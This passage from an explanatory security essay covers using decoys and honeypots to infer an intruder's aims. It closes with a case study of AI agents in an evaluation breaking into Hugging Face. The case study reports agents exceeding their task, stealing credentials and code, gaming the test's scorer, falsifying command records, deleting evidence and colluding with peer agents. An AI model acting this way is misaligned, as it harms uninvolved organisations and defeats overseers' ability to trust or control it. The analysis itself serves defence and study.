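| Tamper with a model | A decoy registry entry that appears editable | Tries to upload a replacement | The intruder is testing what the identity may do |

The order in which an intruder opens files, and how much of each they read, give further evidence of their aims. An intruder who fetches only the headers of the thirty shards, and then copies them all, has checked that the files look genuine and decided they want them. Someone who opens a README, a settings file and a list of users, and never returns to the shards, was more likely looking for keys. Where the software allows it, the defender should also record what the intruder searches for. A search for the name of one unreleased model is much better evidence of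 an aim than access to the search page.

Watching how an intruder uses a stolen key can help reveal their aim, but it may leave several explanations open. In the GrokBot case, hrbrmstr saw the thief try keys on Amazon's cheapest model and still listed three possible aims: to resell the keys, to use the model, or to find out what else the keys could access.

Hammouchi and Lenzini, who built InferD, point out that a single request from an AI agent reveals little, but a series of connected requests can show what the agent is trying to do. They sort visitors into five classes, ranging from scanners that send a few fixed requests to agents that keep a session going over many steps. These classes mostly describe visitors' behavior and skill, so an agent in a long session could still be working for a spy, a thief or a curious student.

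The defender can get a longer interaction only by delaying eviction or running a high-interaction honeypot, and the risk to real systems grows the longer the intruder stays. Learning the intruder's aim is rarely worth that risk unless it would change the defender's response.

### Programs that infer the goal

Shinde and Doshi (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, designed a program that runs a honeypot and changes its decoys to learn what the attacker wants. Most earlier work on deception was meant to delay or confuse attackers.

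A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model for choosing actions when important facts are hidden. Here the hidden facts include the type of attacker. The program assigns a probability to each type and revises the probabilities after each of the attacker's actions, much as in the example above. It then uses them to choose its next deception. "Interactive" means that the program also models the attacker's beliefs, including how a decoy might change them. This matters because an attacker who becomes suspicious may act differently.

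Shinde and Doshi tested the program in simulation and on a real machine, and in both it recognised the attacker's intent significantly better than the deception strategies that honeypots commonly use. This supports the idea that a defender can learn more by choosing each decoy in response to what the attacker has just done than by leaving a fixed set in place.

The result has a narrow scope, however. The model covers one honeypot, from the attacker's entry to their goal, whereas an intruder in a cloud account may touch a key, a bucket and a server that belong to different teams. The program may also do better than an ordinary honeypot and still be wrong too often to act on. A program of this kind compares only types of attacker described in advance. If the intruder's true aim matches none of them, the program will still divide all the probability among them. The worked example has the same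 weakness, since its three shares add up to 100% and leave none for a fourth kind of intruder.

*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) says that an attacker's underlying motives and skills may be hard to learn for certain, and proposes starting with a history of the attacker's actions. A system can use that history to estimate which features of a machine or file the attacker values, and so predict what they will go for next. A defender who knows that an intruder prefers storage buckets to databases can place the next decoy well without knowing the reason for that preference.

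### What distorts the evidence

The choice of bait affects which aims a defender sees. Suppose a company plants eight fake weight files and one fake dataset. An intruder who opened one at random would choose a weight file 89% of the time. After a few alerts, the company might conclude that every intruder wanted its weights. InferD's imitation of Ollama had a similar effect when it drew requests for small open models. A company that wants to compare aims should plant similar numbers of each kind of decoy and make them about equally easy to find.

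The mix of alerts may be a misleading guide to intruders' aims. Gans's model implies that alerts from fake weights may fall because intruders have learned to check for fakes, not because they have lost interest in stealing weights.

Automated tools often take everything, in an order that may reflect only how the files are listed. S3 normally lists files by name, so a script that works down the list will open a folder called `checkpoints` before one called `training-data`, and a responder could mistake this for a preference. Spreading decoys through the alphabet helps distinguish such a script from an intruder who goes straight to a folder near the end.

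An intruder can also mislead the defender on purpose. Someone who suspects that a dataset is a decoy could read it to suggest an interest in data, while using a second stolen key to copy the model weights. The intruder can't easily change the provider's log but can choose what to do knowing that it will be logged. Reading the decoy reveals that the first key is stolen, so this tactic makes sense mainly for an intruder who has several keys.

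Aims can also change during an intrusion. A thief who came for model access may find the weights and realise they could be sold, or may sell their access to the system to a buyer with different aims. The touch at 02:14 is evidence about what the person using the key wanted at that moment.

If the responder revokes the session after the intruder has copied 8 MB, nobody will learn whether the intruder would have copied all 141 GB, opened the fake dataset next or left. The company has to accept this uncertainty if it wants to stop intruders early.

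### How observers read the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence than a single alert, and investigators still changed their view of its purpose as they learned more.

When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which AI model the intruder had used or who was running it. The company wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting, and it reported the case to law enforcement. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Both accounts described the method correctly but gave no motive. No criminal or spy was directing the agents, although a reader would naturally have pictured one.

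OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. According to the company's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

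The matching credentials did much to establish who was behind the intrusion. A decoy key could provide the same kind of link, because each one is planted in only one place. If investigators at another company find that key among an intruder's files, they know the two cases are connected.

The purpose took longer to work out. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructed the intrusion, partly from the agents' own logs, which investigators had retrieved from a machine the agents had taken over elsewhere. In the summary that Schneier on Security reproduces, the company concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. OpenAI similarly said that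 the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

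The agents had little need for stolen answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task. They broke into Hugging Face largely because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve that way, and they hoped that Hugging Face's records of other test runs would help them fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check.

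METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents kept going when they could already produce the flags. However, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI models that it calls often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications METR found were small tests that the agents said were meant to trick the scorer, not human investigators, but more extensive ones might have been harder to spot.

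The intruder may also have had no single aim. More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack within hours. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Hugging Face could not have worked out the agents' aims from a log of which files they touched. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They also encrypted a private archive of test material, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public page. Data thieves do the same things, and an archive of test material could also interest an agent that wanted the test answers, an agent that wanted to understand the scorer, or a rival company.

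The agents' own words could mislead too. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* is an outside reconstruction from more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had left on public websites. It reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal messages for information about their evaluation. It also reports that one agent labelled servers and credentials "LOOT" and that agents tried to delete evidence. Those details alone suggest a criminal gang, but the search is a much better clue to the agents' purpose than the label.

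Knowing the source of an alert can lead to the opposite mistake, which is to assume the alert is harmless without asking what the source is trying to do. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI received an alert about a scan of its research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

### Whether decoys played a part

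Neither company mentions a decoy that raised an alarm. Hugging Face found the intrusion through its ordinary security signals. Its disclosure mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", but this appears to mean diversions by the intruder. OpenAI describes alerts about a network scan, a server failure and unusual requests from an internal identity. It lists "deception-based tripwires" only among the measures it has been adding since the incident. Either company could have had decoys that it chose not to mention.

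A decoy key might have given Hugging Face an earlier warning. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first made one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines reveal its stored settings and credentials at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They posted credentials to their message board within half an hour, and first ran a command of their own on such a machine at 16:07. They tested at least some of the credentials they found. If one of the credentials on the first machine had been a decoy, they might well have tried it in the eleven and a half hours before they ran that command.

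That alert would have shown that somebody had read the machine's settings and was trying its keys from outside. It would have given the company reason to replace every credential on the machine, but no sign that an AI evaluation was involved. To learn more about the intruder's aim, Hugging Face would have needed a decoy suited to that aim, such as a private dataset that seemed to hold ExploitGym solutions, and before July it had no obvious reason to plant one. An agent that opened such a dataset would also have seemed to be stealing answers, the explanation METR later found mostly wrong.
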